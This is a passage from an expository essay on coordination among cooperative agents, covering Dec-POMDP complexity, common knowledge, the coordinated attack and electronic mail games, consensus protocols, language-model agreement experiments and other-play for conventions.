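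Control theorists had encountered the problem decades earlier. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published an example with two controllers that share one cost and act once each. A simple linear rule would be optimal if the second controller knew what the first had seen, but Witsenhausen showed that without that knowledge a more complicated rule beats every linear one. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) traces the idea of a non-classical information structure to his later work. In such a structure, no single decision-maker remembers everything, so standard methods of working backwards from the last step fail. In 1982 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that a simple decision problem for two decision-makers is NP-complete. In 1985 Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans published a study of the complexity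 of problems in which the agents do not act in sequence. Bernstein and colleagues strengthened these results.

Their proof turns a puzzle about floor tiles into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether a square floor can be covered with given types of tile when rules limit which types may be neighbours and one corner must have a particular type. In the 2000 version of the task, two squares are picked at random, and Alice is shown one and Bob the other. Each names a tile type for their own square. The pair loses a point if they name different types for the same square, incompatible types for neighbouring squares or the wrong type for the corner. They can be sure of losing no points only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole floor, so finding a perfect joint policy means solving the puzzle.

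The floor can be huge even when the task is short. A 1,024-by-1,024 floor has more than a million squares, but 20 binary digits can identify any one of them. A task of about 40 steps is therefore long enough to give each player the location of one square, one digit at a time.

This example also shows why the exact result may matter less than it seems to. On such a floor, the two squares are identical, adjacent or in the corner fewer than ten times in a million, so players who name tiles at random lose less than 0.00001 points on average. The theorem shows that eliminating this loss is hard, but a team that accepts it doesn't need to compute a plan.

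Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, argued that even approximating the best joint plan can be too hard. They represented teams by multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a questioner examines several partners who cannot talk to one another and compares their answers. Complexity theorists can design these protocols so that partners with a true claim can always pass, while partners with a false one fail a large share of the time, whatever they say. A nearly perfect strategy therefore shows that the claim is true, just as a perfect one would, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a score within a small fixed distance of *B* on every task.

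### What communication changes

If Alice and Bob could compare squares before answering, they would only have to find two tile types that obey the rules for those two squares, rather than tile the whole floor. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) proved a general version of this in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. They added messages to the Dec-POMDP and assumed that messages arrive instantly and without error. If sending them also carries no penalty, no policy does better than having every agent share everything it observes, and the team can plan as if it were one agent.

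How much this helps depends on what the agents can observe. The table gives the complexity of finding the best policies, with "polynomial" for problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time:

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages that may cost something | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Their pooled observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete | Polynomial |
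| Even their pooled observations leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Free messages thus remove the extra difficulty of planning for a team, which supports the optimistic argument about agents that can talk. But the agents must be able to send them throughout the task. If they can talk only beforehand, they can agree on a plan but still have to compute it. If sending a message can carry a penalty, the worst case is as hard as with no messages, because the team must also work out when a message is worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, likewise found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they considered.

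Making a team's planning problem easier can also make the team perform worse. Pynadath and Tambe point out that cutting off all of a team's sensors would lower the complexity from NEXP to NP, but the team's score would probably fall too. Sharing observations, by contrast, can make planning easier and also raise the best possible score.

### Whether hard planning means lasting miscoordination

The worst-case hardness results show that no method can quickly find the best plan for every task, but they don't show how often the hard tasks occur or how much a team loses on them. Planning for a single agent with an incomplete view is probably intractable in the worst case too, but few people conclude from this that single agents cannot act well.

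Many team tasks have structure that makes them easier to solve. Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of problem whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. They studied cases where one agent's actions do not affect another's part of the world, and cases where the team only has to reach a goal. For some useful classes of goal-directed problem, they gave algorithms that find the best plan in polynomial time. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) deals with tasks, such as some multi-robot navigation problems, in which the starting state is uncertain but nothing afterwards happens by chance. Its method splits the team's problem into a series of single-agent problems and can handle large tasks efficiently, but it is unsuitable when actions have random effects.

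Approximate methods also do well on some tasks without this structure. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) considered policies that depend only on an agent's most recent observations. They calculated an upper limit on any joint policy's score by solving an easier version of the task, in which the agents learn the true state from time to time. On Box Pushing, a standard test with robots, their plans for up to 100 steps came within 1% of this limit. The planner examined only a minute fraction of the possible joint policies. Even if each agent had only two actions and two observations, the number of joint policies for 100 steps would have more than 10²⁹ digits.

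Sinha and colleagues give each agent a fixed amount of memory and improve one agent's policy at a time. Their method runs in polynomial time, comes close to the best known scores on several standard tests, and does better when the agents have more memory. The method guarantees only a local optimum, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own part alone. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) also plans for one agent after another, which exponentially reduces the computation needed for each step. The paper nevertheless reports a widespread belief that finding guaranteed near-optimal solutions is infeasible in general.

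These results make it unlikely that hardness alone causes large losses on every complex task. But the evidence comes from tasks that researchers can write down as complete tables of states and probabilities, and nobody has such a table for a software project. Pynadath and Tambe warn that even when the planning problem can be solved in polynomial time, the computation grows with the number of states and may be impractical. For such tasks, one usually can't calculate a useful upper limit either, so a team could fall far short of *B* without anyone knowing.

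More computing power can shrink the shortfall on a fixed task without making it feasible to find the best plan for a longer one. A computer that checks a billion joint policies a second would get through every policy for the four-step task in the table above in about a second, but would need about 146 years for five steps. A computer a million times faster would finish five steps in 77 minutes, but would need about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ years for six. Good planners don't check every policy, so they can handle much longer tasks than this, but in the worst case the time they need still grows explosively.

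Replacing the group with one mind that makes all the plans would not help unless it also combined what the agents observe during the task. Bernstein and colleagues proved their result for a central planner that knows the whole model and writes every agent's policy in advance. The problem comes from the separation of information during the task, so a single AI that controls two robots still faces it if the robots cannot exchange what they see. If several agents with a common goal fall short for this reason alone, one superintelligent planner with the same computing power might fall short as well.

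### Poor plans and clashing plans

Limited computing power can lead to two quite different kinds of failure. A team may follow a compatible plan that is worse than the best one, or its members may each compute a different plan and act on parts that do not fit together. A small game from Sinha and colleagues shows the difference. Alice and Bob each choose *a* or *b* and share the payoff:

| | Bob chooses *a* | Bob chooses *b* |
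|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses *a* | 2 | −10 |
| Alice chooses *b* | −10 | 6 |

The best plan is for both players to choose *b*. If both choose *a*, they score 4 points less than they would under the best plan, but neither can raise the payoff alone, because if only one player switched, it would fall to −10. The 4-point loss counts as miscoordination even though both players follow their plan.

A planner can easily get stuck on the worse plan. One common method starts with a guess about Bob's behaviour, finds Alice's best reply, then finds Bob's best reply to that, and continues until nothing changes. If Bob chooses *a* with probability *p*, Alice expects 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) from *a* and −10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from *b*, so she should choose *a* whenever *p* is above 4/7. A starting guess of *p* = 0.9 therefore leads to the plan worth 2, while 0.1 leads to the plan worth 6.

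Now suppose the planner draws *p* at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. It settles on *a* with probability 3/7 and on *b* with probability 4/7. If one planner does this and tells both players the result, they average 30/7, or about 4.3 points, which is 1.7 below the best score. If Alice and Bob each run the same method separately and play their part of their own plan, they clash with probability 2 × 3/7 × 4/7 = 24/49. Their average falls to −18/7, or about −2.6, so they lose 6.9 points by clashing, on top of the 1.7 lost to imperfect planning.

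Better planning would fix both problems in this game. Sinha and colleagues make the early calculations risk-seeking, so that high payoffs count for more than their probability warrants. The small chance of getting 6 then makes Alice choose *b* even when *p* is 0.9. Their method gradually removes this bias, so the final plan maximizes the ordinary average payoff. In their example, both starting guesses now lead to the plan worth 6, so two separate planners that used the method from those guesses would agree.

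They would agree because only one plan is best. In larger tasks, many different plans may score within 1% of the best, and one agent's half of one plan may not work with the other agent's half of another. A better planning method can therefore raise the score of each agent's plan without making the plans more alike. If several plans tie for best, even perfect planners could choose different ones, as with the two codes for the light in Cat and Dog.

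Clashes can also occur when computing a plan is easy. Hayler and colleagues asked language models to write a complete joint policy, as computer code, for each of several small Dec-POMDPs. The policies scored higher when both parts came from the same program than when the researchers combined parts from programs written independently. Because the tasks were deliberately simple, this result is evidence about incompatible strategies but provides little evidence about computational hardness.

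A team can often prevent clashes without finding the best plan. One agent can compute a plan and send each of the others its part, or all of them can compute the same plan by running the same program with the same inputs, starting guess and rule for breaking ties. Both methods depend on shared preparation. Agents running the same program may still produce incompatible plans if each first updates its model of the task from its own experience, for instance, if one robot has learned that a corridor is blocked and the other has not.

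## Acting together without common knowledge

The robot that found the corridor blocked can tell its partner, and both can then plan with the same map. But if messages sometimes go missing, the first robot doesn't know whether its partner got the news. The partner can confirm, but the confirmation may go missing too, and whoever sends the latest message is always unsure whether it arrived. The robots therefore never reach common knowledge, in which both know about the corridor, both know that both know, and so on without end. Some kinds of joint action are impossible without common knowledge. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, but agents who share one payoff often lose little because of it.

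### What common knowledge requires

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define common knowledge in steps. For a fact φ, *E*φ means that everyone in the group knows φ. *E*²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and *E*ᵏφ repeats "everyone knows that" *k* times. The fact is common knowledge if *E*ᵏφ is true for every *k*. Distributed knowledge, a much weaker state, is what someone would know if they combined all the members' knowledge. The pooled-information score *P* assumes that every agent has all the group's distributed knowledge.

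A puzzle about muddy children shows why the levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks several times whether either child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and concluded that he was muddy. Since he said no, she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes.

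The father told the children only what each could already see, that someone was muddy. But before he spoke, Alice didn't know that Bob knew this, because her own forehead might have been clean, and then Bob would have seen no mud. After the announcement, each child knew that the other knew, knew that the other knew that, and so on, because each heard it and saw the other hear it. If the father had told them privately, neither could ever have worked out the answer.

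A group can get common knowledge from a public event like this one, or from membership in a community, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means. Halpern and Moses point out that the counterpart to community membership in computer systems is information that designers put into every program before it joins the system. They find it much less obvious how programs that only exchange messages could imitate a public announcement. A company can therefore make a rule common knowledge among its agents by installing it in all of them, but it is harder to do the same with news that arises during the task.

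### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the standard example in 1978. Two army divisions are camped on hills above a valley that the enemy holds. If they attack together they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have not agreed on a plan and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

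General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he will not attack until B confirms. B's confirmation also arrives, but B doesn't know that it did. Since he knows A is waiting for it, he wants a confirmation of his confirmation. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge, and the generals need infinitely many levels.

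Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no plan can work. Suppose a plan guaranteed that the generals attack together or not at all, and let *d* be the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. *d* can't be zero, because B would then know nothing about the attack. So there is a last message, and its sender attacks whether or not it arrives, because he can't tell the difference. Since nobody may attack alone, the other general must also attack even if this message is lost. Then *d* − 1 delivered messages would be enough, which contradicts the choice of *d*.

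*A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives the general result as two theorems. If messages may go undelivered, the arrival of a message can never become common knowledge. And if a plan guarantees a joint attack, the attack must be common knowledge among the generals when it happens. Smarter generals would do no better, because Halpern and Moses already treat each general as knowing everything that follows from what it has seen.

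Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, write that common knowledge is necessary for perfect coordination. A team that can tolerate an occasional mismatch has more options.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) turned the generals' problem into a game in which players weigh risks instead of insisting on certainty. He found that a tiny risk of losing messages can still prevent coordination altogether.

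In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players, Lizzi and Joanna, must each act or wait. On 51% of days there is nothing to gain, and anyone who acts loses 20. On the other 49% there is an opportunity, and each gains 10 if both act. If only one acts, she loses 20 and the other gets nothing. If both wait, neither gains or loses.

Only Lizzi learns whether there is an opportunity. If there is, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, which automatically replies, and the exchange continues until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so 99 get through on average. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

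If Joanna has received nothing, there is almost certainly no opportunity, so she waits. Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message went missing, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The chance that Joanna never got the message is therefore

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 0.5025.

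In that case Joanna waits, so Lizzi would lose 20 by acting. In the other case Lizzi would gain at most 10. Her expected payoff from acting is at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, or about −5.1, so she waits.

Joanna can work this out. If she has received one message and gets no answer to her reply, there is again a 0.5025 chance that the reply was lost. In that case Lizzi has no confirmation and waits, so Joanna waits too. The same argument applies after any larger number of messages, so perfectly rational players never act, even when they know from 99 messages that there is an opportunity.

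This argument takes a separate step for each message. Players who could follow only the first ten steps would still act after a long exchange and would usually do better than perfect reasoners, so greater reasoning ability can make coordination worse in this game.

### When both players bear the loss

Lizzi and Joanna want the same outcome on most days, but each cares only about her own losses. Suppose instead that they both lose 20 whenever only one of them acts, with everything else unchanged. They now have one shared payoff.

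They agree that Lizzi will act whenever there is an opportunity, and Joanna will act if she has received any message. On days with an opportunity, the first message arrives 99% of the time and both act. The other 1% of the time, Lizzi acts alone. The average is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7.

The rule would be useless if a player did better to break it, and the likeliest to do so is Lizzi when she has received no reply. The table gives her payoffs if Joanna follows the rule:

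| Lizzi's choice without a reply | Her message went missing (0.5025) | Joanna's reply went missing (0.4975) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, separate losses | −20 | 10 | about −5.1 |
| Wait, separate losses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act, shared losses | −20 | 10 | about −5.1 |
| Wait, shared losses | 0 | −20 | about −9.9 |

Acting is no better for Lizzi than before, but waiting is worse, because if Joanna got the message, she will act, and Lizzi now shares the loss if Joanna acts alone. So Lizzi acts even without a reply. If she has received a reply, she knows that Joanna will act and does best to join her. Joanna does best to act if she gets a message, because Lizzi is certain to act, and to wait if she doesn't, because there is then a 99% chance that there is no opportunity. Neither player can gain by breaking the rule, so the unravelling stops at its second step.

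This stability doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because players who share a payoff can never gain by departing from the best joint plan. In this game, the rule is the best plan as long as its average payoff is more than zero, the amount the pair would get on these days by never acting.

With pooled information, both players would know of every opportunity, so on these days *P* is 10 and *B*, the best score with a plan agreed beforehand, is 9.7. Better reasoning can't reduce this gap of 0.3, and neither can more confirmations. If Lizzi acts only after a reply, the dangerous case becomes a missing reply instead of a missing first message, and the average falls to 0.99 × 9.7, or about 9.6. Each further confirmation that the rule requires multiplies the average by another 0.99.

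However, the rule isn't the only stable plan. If each player expects the other always to wait, each does best by waiting too, and they earn nothing. Good reasoners can see that the rule is better, but each also needs a reason to expect the other to follow it. If a designer has installed the rule in both agents, they have that reason. How such rules arise among agents from different designers is a separate problem.

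### How much belief is enough

Suppose a player thinks her partner will act with probability *r*. With separate losses, acting is worth 10*r* − 20(1 − *r*) and waiting is worth 0, so she should act if *r* is above 2/3. With shared losses, waiting is worth −20*r*, so she should act if *r* is above 0.4. When Lizzi has no reply, her *r* is 0.4975, which is between the two thresholds, so on the same evidence she waits when losses are separate and acts when they are shared.

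Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, generalised the idea of common knowledge. A group *p*-believes a fact when each member gives it a probability of at least *p*. The fact is common *p*-belief if the group *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that the group does so, and so on through every higher level. Common knowledge is essentially the case where *p* is 1. To establish common *p*-belief without checking every level, it is enough to find an event that has happened and that, whenever it happens, leads everyone to give a probability of at least *p* to its having happened and of at least *p* to the fact.

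When Lizzi's first message arrives in the e-mail game, Joanna is certain that it has. Lizzi is certain if she gets a reply, and otherwise assigns a probability of 0.4975 to its arrival. The opportunity is then common *p*-belief for any *p* up to 0.4975. A longer exchange doesn't raise this figure, because one player is always left waiting for an answer, with the same odds that her last message arrived.

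Switching off the automatic replies would raise the level of common belief. Lizzi would then always believe with probability 0.99 that her one message had arrived, and Joanna, on receiving it, would be certain that Lizzi was going to act. The opportunity would be common 0.99-belief, which is above both thresholds, so even players with separate losses could follow the rule. Automatic replies do harm in that version because a player who doesn't receive one has reason to doubt that her last message arrived. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* finds that players can also choose the risky action if a mediator informs both of them in the same way and messages fail rarely enough. The paper concludes that the design of the communication protocol matters more than how many levels of knowledge the players reach.

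### When a rare mismatch is expensive

If each message is lost with probability ε and a mismatch carries a penalty of *L*, the rule falls short of the pooled-information score by ε(10 + *L*). With a 1% loss rate and a penalty of 20, the shortfall is 0.3. If the penalty is 990, the shortfall is 10, and the team would do just as well by never acting.

An agent with enough time can reduce ε. If Lizzi sends two copies of her first message and they fail independently, the chance that both are lost is 0.0001. Even with a mismatch penalty of 990, the average then returns to 9.9. More capable agents may well think of such precautions themselves. But one broken cable can stop every copy, and an urgent decision leaves no time for a second attempt.

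The result is less favourable when the agents have to plan for the worst pattern of lost messages, as when an enemy chooses which messengers to capture. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) examines a method that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch designed for this case. The agents exchange messages for *R* rounds, and one of them secretly draws a number from 1 to *R* and passes it on. Each agent counts how many levels of "everyone knows" it has reached, and attacks only if it has learned the number and its count is at least that high. The counts of any two agents never differ by more than one, so they can disagree only if the number equals the higher count. An enemy who can't see the number can make this happen with probability at most 1/*R*.

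Varghese and Lynch showed that no method can reduce the risk below 1/(*R* + 1) in *R* rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raise this lower limit to 1/*R*, so the method is exactly optimal. With 100 rounds, the worst-case risk is 1%, and halving it takes 100 more. A cleverer agent can't find a better method, but a faster channel can lower the risk by giving it time for more rounds.

Timing can matter even when no messages are lost. Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems can't guarantee exactly simultaneous action, because no agent knows precisely when its message will arrive. Weaker guarantees are often possible, such as all agents acting within a fixed time of one another. Whether that is enough depends on the task. If two programs switch to a new file format a second apart, they may just have to resend a few files, but two robots that put down a heavy load a second apart may drop it.

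### Agreement when an agent may crash

Agents can also fail to agree even when every message arrives, if they don't know how long messages take and one of them may stop working. Suppose three agents must choose between plans 0 and 1, and one has gone silent. If it has crashed, the other two will wait forever unless they decide without it. If it is only slow, deciding without it may mean missing a vote that would have changed the result.

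*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that agents will reach agreement if one of them may crash. The agents have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Messages may take arbitrarily long, but every one arrives correctly and exactly once. The agents may have unlimited memory, so the result doesn't come from any weakness in their reasoning.

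The proof begins by showing that some set of initial votes leaves both plans possible. If we change the agents' votes one at a time, from a set that leads to plan 0 to a set that leads to plan 1, at some point a change to one agent's vote must flip the result. But if that agent is silent from the beginning, the others can't see its vote and must reach the same result in both cases. So at least one of the two sets of votes leaves the result open. Fischer and colleagues then show that events can always occur in an order that delivers the oldest waiting message and still leaves both plans possible. Repeating this keeps the agents undecided for ever. No agent crashes in this endless run, but because one could, the agents can't simply wait until they have heard from everyone.

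Like the generals' problem, the theorem concerns what a protocol can guarantee. A protocol can ensure that agents never decide on different plans, but then it can't also guarantee that they will finish deciding. Fischer and colleagues note that their result doesn't make agreement impossible in practice, but shows a need for more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as finishing with probability 1.

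Tossing coins meets the weaker demand. Aspnes, in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, describes the earliest such protocol, by Michael Ben-Or. With three agents, of which at most one may crash, each round has two stages:

1. Each agent sends its current preference to all three, itself included, and waits for two votes. If they match, it sends everyone a message that ratifies that plan. If they don't, it sends a blank.
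2. Each agent again waits for two messages. If both ratify the same plan, it decides on that plan. If only one does, it adopts the plan as its preference for the next round. If both are blank, it tosses a coin to choose its next preference.

Two different plans can't both be ratified in one round, since each needs two of the three votes. If one agent decides after seeing two ratifications, any other agent that waits for two of the three messages must see at least one of them. It then adopts the same plan and decides on it in the next round. The coins break deadlocks. Even with the worst possible timing, the agents' preferences have at least a one in eight chance of matching after each round, so the chance that they have never matched in 40 rounds is below 0.5%. An endless run is still possible, but has probability zero. With many agents, it can take a very large number of rounds before the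 coins happen to match.

Most practical systems depend on timing instead. If an agent has not answered within, say, five seconds, the others assume it has crashed and carry on without it. This guess may be wrong, so a careful protocol uses timeouts only to decide when to replace a leader. A wrong guess then causes a delay but cannot produce two different decisions. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) notes that many well-known protocols implicitly assume partial synchrony. Aspnes describes one version of this assumption, in which messages may be slow for an unknown period but eventually arrive within a known time limit.

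### Experiments on consensus among language models

None of these theorems rules out agreement when messages arrive on time and no agent crashes. Agents that can all see one another's proposals could agree in a single round by adopting the lowest number proposed. Yet language models often fail at such tasks, and their failures show how much agreement depends on having a rule for choosing.

In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed copies of one model in networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents, where each could message only its neighbours. In one task, all the agents had to settle on the same answer, 0 or 1, with enough rounds for information to cross the network at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, o4-mini in 92% of cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 69% and Llama 4 Scout in 67%. Success rates varied more when the agents had to choose a single leader,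 from 19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is good evidence that better models solve simple agreement problems, though performance on the full set of tasks fell as the networks grew.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a slightly harder task. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on one of these starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. In every round, each agent sent everyone a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Of 600 runs without saboteurs, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failed runs reached the 50-round limit before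 two thirds voted to stop.

Both models are small, and the gap between them fits the view that agreement improves with ability. But the groups' problem was that they had no rule for turning a list of numbers into a choice, even though everyone saw every proposal. Newer models have a similar problem. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams had to invent a code, pass information through it within a limited number of rounds, and cut the right wire at the right time. Across seven models, communication failures caused about 60% of losses and reasoning errors about 25%. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash, communication failures caused about 75%, usually because the team never established a shared code. Other language models classified the losses, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern.

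Doubt about whether everyone shares the goal causes further losses. Berdoz and colleagues told some groups that saboteurs might be present, although none were. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with this warning and 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long with the warning. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) reports a similar effect in coordination games with messages. Restricting which messages were visible to agents reduced cooperation only if the agents knew about the restriction. The e-mail game suggests why this knowledge matters. An agent that suspects its partner has missed a message, or wants something else, has to allow for the chance that it will act alone.

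Actual saboteurs did much more harm in the tests by Berdoz and colleagues, where even one sharply reduced the chance of agreement. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may misbehave in any way. A classic theorem establishes that *N* fully connected agents, *B* of them Byzantine, can guarantee agreement if and only if *N* is at least 3*B* + 1. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether language models reach agreement when it is possible under this theorem. The honest agents were 15 copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and should have been able to tolerate up to seven saboteurs. In one set of ten trials, they agreed in seven with no saboteurs and in only one with two saboteurs. Allowing more rounds didn't reliably help.

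Anand and Pappas then added a filter, a fixed rule outside the model, that removed the few highest and lowest of the other agents' proposals before each agent saw them. Agreement rose to about 100%. In a separate test without saboteurs, removing the six highest and six lowest numbers raised agreement from six trials in ten to all ten, probably because the remaining numbers were already close together. The models were no more intelligent than before, but the saboteurs didn't know about the filter and had orders to push towards the extremes, which it removes. Anand and Pappas warn that a more sophisticated saboteur could get past the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

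## Arbitrary conventions and agents built separately

The language models that failed to agree on a number lacked a rule for choosing among their proposals, and almost any rule would have worked. A company can give all its agents the same rule, but agents from different companies have to arrive at the same one independently. When several rules are equally good, the task gives them no reason to pick one over another.

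### Options that differ only in name

The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in *Convention* (1969). Drivers in Britain keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, and they would keep right if they expected that instead. The expectation can come from a law, an agreement or habit. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considered people who have none of these to rely on. In his best-known puzzle, you have lost a friend in New York City and have to guess where to meet. Any street corner would do if your friend went there too, but a famous place is a better choice because it is a focal point, a place each of you can expect the other to choose.

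Hu and colleagues point out that focal points usually depend on names and other features that mean something to both people because of their shared background. Suppose instead that two agents face *n* options that differ only in name, and neither knows the other's names for them. Any argument for the first option becomes an equally good argument for the second if we swap the names. A method that depends only on the structure of the problem must therefore choose each option with probability 1/*n*, and two agents who use it will match with probability *n* × (1/*n*)², or 1/*n*, however intelligent they are.

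Intelligence becomes useful once agents share a slight tendency toward one option. Suppose there are ten meeting places, and each friend goes to the station with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. They meet with probability 0.7² + 0.3²/9, or 50%. If one knows the other's habits, she always goes to the station, and they meet 70% of the time. If both know each other's habits, both go to the station and always meet.

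### The lever game

Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers to show how agents can coordinate without shared names for their options. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they share a reward of 1 if they pull the same one. With ten identical levers they can only guess, so they average 0.1. In another version, the reward for matching on one of the levers is only 0.9. Strangers who choose at random among the other nine match one time in nine and average 0.11, but if both pull the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 every time. Lowering one lever's reward therefore raises *N*, the best score without prior agreement, from 0.1 to 0.9.

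Ordinary self-play doesn't find this solution, because it trains an agent to score as high as possible with a copy of itself, and the highest-scoring policy always pulls one of the levers worth 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents earned the full reward in training but failed when paired with agents from other training runs. An agent trained with a better optimiser would even more reliably avoid the one lever that separately trained agents can agree on.

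Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the first agent follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Other-play instead maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the task's symmetries φ. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves all the task's probabilities and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, a symmetry can shuffle the nine better levers but can't move the odd one, so a pair that always pulls the third lever averages 1/9 and a pair that always pulls the odd lever averages 0.9. To train agents this way, programmers give each one its own randomly relabelled version of the task.

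The odd lever is the right choice only if enough partners reason the same way. Suppose a fraction *f* of potential partners pull it and the rest choose at random among the other nine. Pulling the odd lever then earns 0.9*f* on average and pulling any other earns (1 − *f*)/9, so the odd lever is the better choice if *f* is above about 11%. Agents from ordinary self-play never pull it (*f* = 0), so an agent that did would earn nothing with them.

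Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the colours supply the symmetries. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method:

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with agents from other runs |
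|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Self-play with both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard. All four methods produced nearly the same score with a training partner. Some of the self-play agents' conventions were bizarre. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner in another pairing took the hint to mean "play your second card".

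Some of the more powerful agents coordinated less well. With other-play alone, the simplest neural networks cooperated almost perfectly with networks from other training runs, but larger ones developed different strategies and their cross-play scores fell. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to reason about their partners to increasing depth, with each level learning to respond to the levels below it. From the first level to the fifth, an agent's score with a training partner rose from 1.0 to 7.2, but its score with a partner it had not trained with rose only from 1.1 to 2.0.

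Agents trained to play with strangers also did better with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.8 points with an agent trained by the combined method and 9.2 with a strong self-play agent. The sample is small, but the combined method's agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and lower in only 3.

### When several policies survive other-play

Treutlein and colleagues defined the label-free coordination game to study the ties that other-play can leave between equally good policies. Each designer receives the same task with different, randomly chosen names for its agents, states, actions and observations. The designer trains a joint policy for all the agents but keeps only one of them. The agents kept by different designers then play together, with the names translated back.

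In their simplest example, two agents each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each agent sees what the other chose. Both choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Agents who follow the same rule average half a point, whichever rule it is, and the two rules do equally well under other-play. If one agent repeats and the other switches, every first-round match leads to a second-round mismatch, and the average is minus half a point. If two designers each pick one of the rules at random, their agents therefore average zero.

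Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a shared preference for simplicity might favour repeating. A more capable agent may be better at spotting such a reason, but the reason helps only if the partner gives it the same weight. Treutlein and colleagues' tie-breaking rule avoids this problem by ranking policies with a randomly generated formula that all the designers share. In their tests, the rule made agents from separate runs compatible.

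### Learning from failed attempts

Agents that meet repeatedly can use chance to create a convention. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied such games in 1990, and Treutlein and colleagues describe a later algorithm in which agents choose at random among the best actions until they succeed. With two identical options, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the agents fail an average of (1 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 1 time before they first succeed. If they then repeat the choice that worked, they lose an average of one round in total, whether they play ten rounds or ten thousand.

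Agents that see each other's choices can often learn faster by reasoning about a failure. With three identical levers, two players who fail to match leave one lever untouched, so both can pull it next. They fail in the first round with probability 2/3 and never again, which makes three levers easier than two. With ten levers, a failed first round distinguishes the two levers they pulled from the other eight. If both players then choose at random between those two, they lose an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 rounds, whereas players who kept choosing at random among all ten would lose an average of nine.

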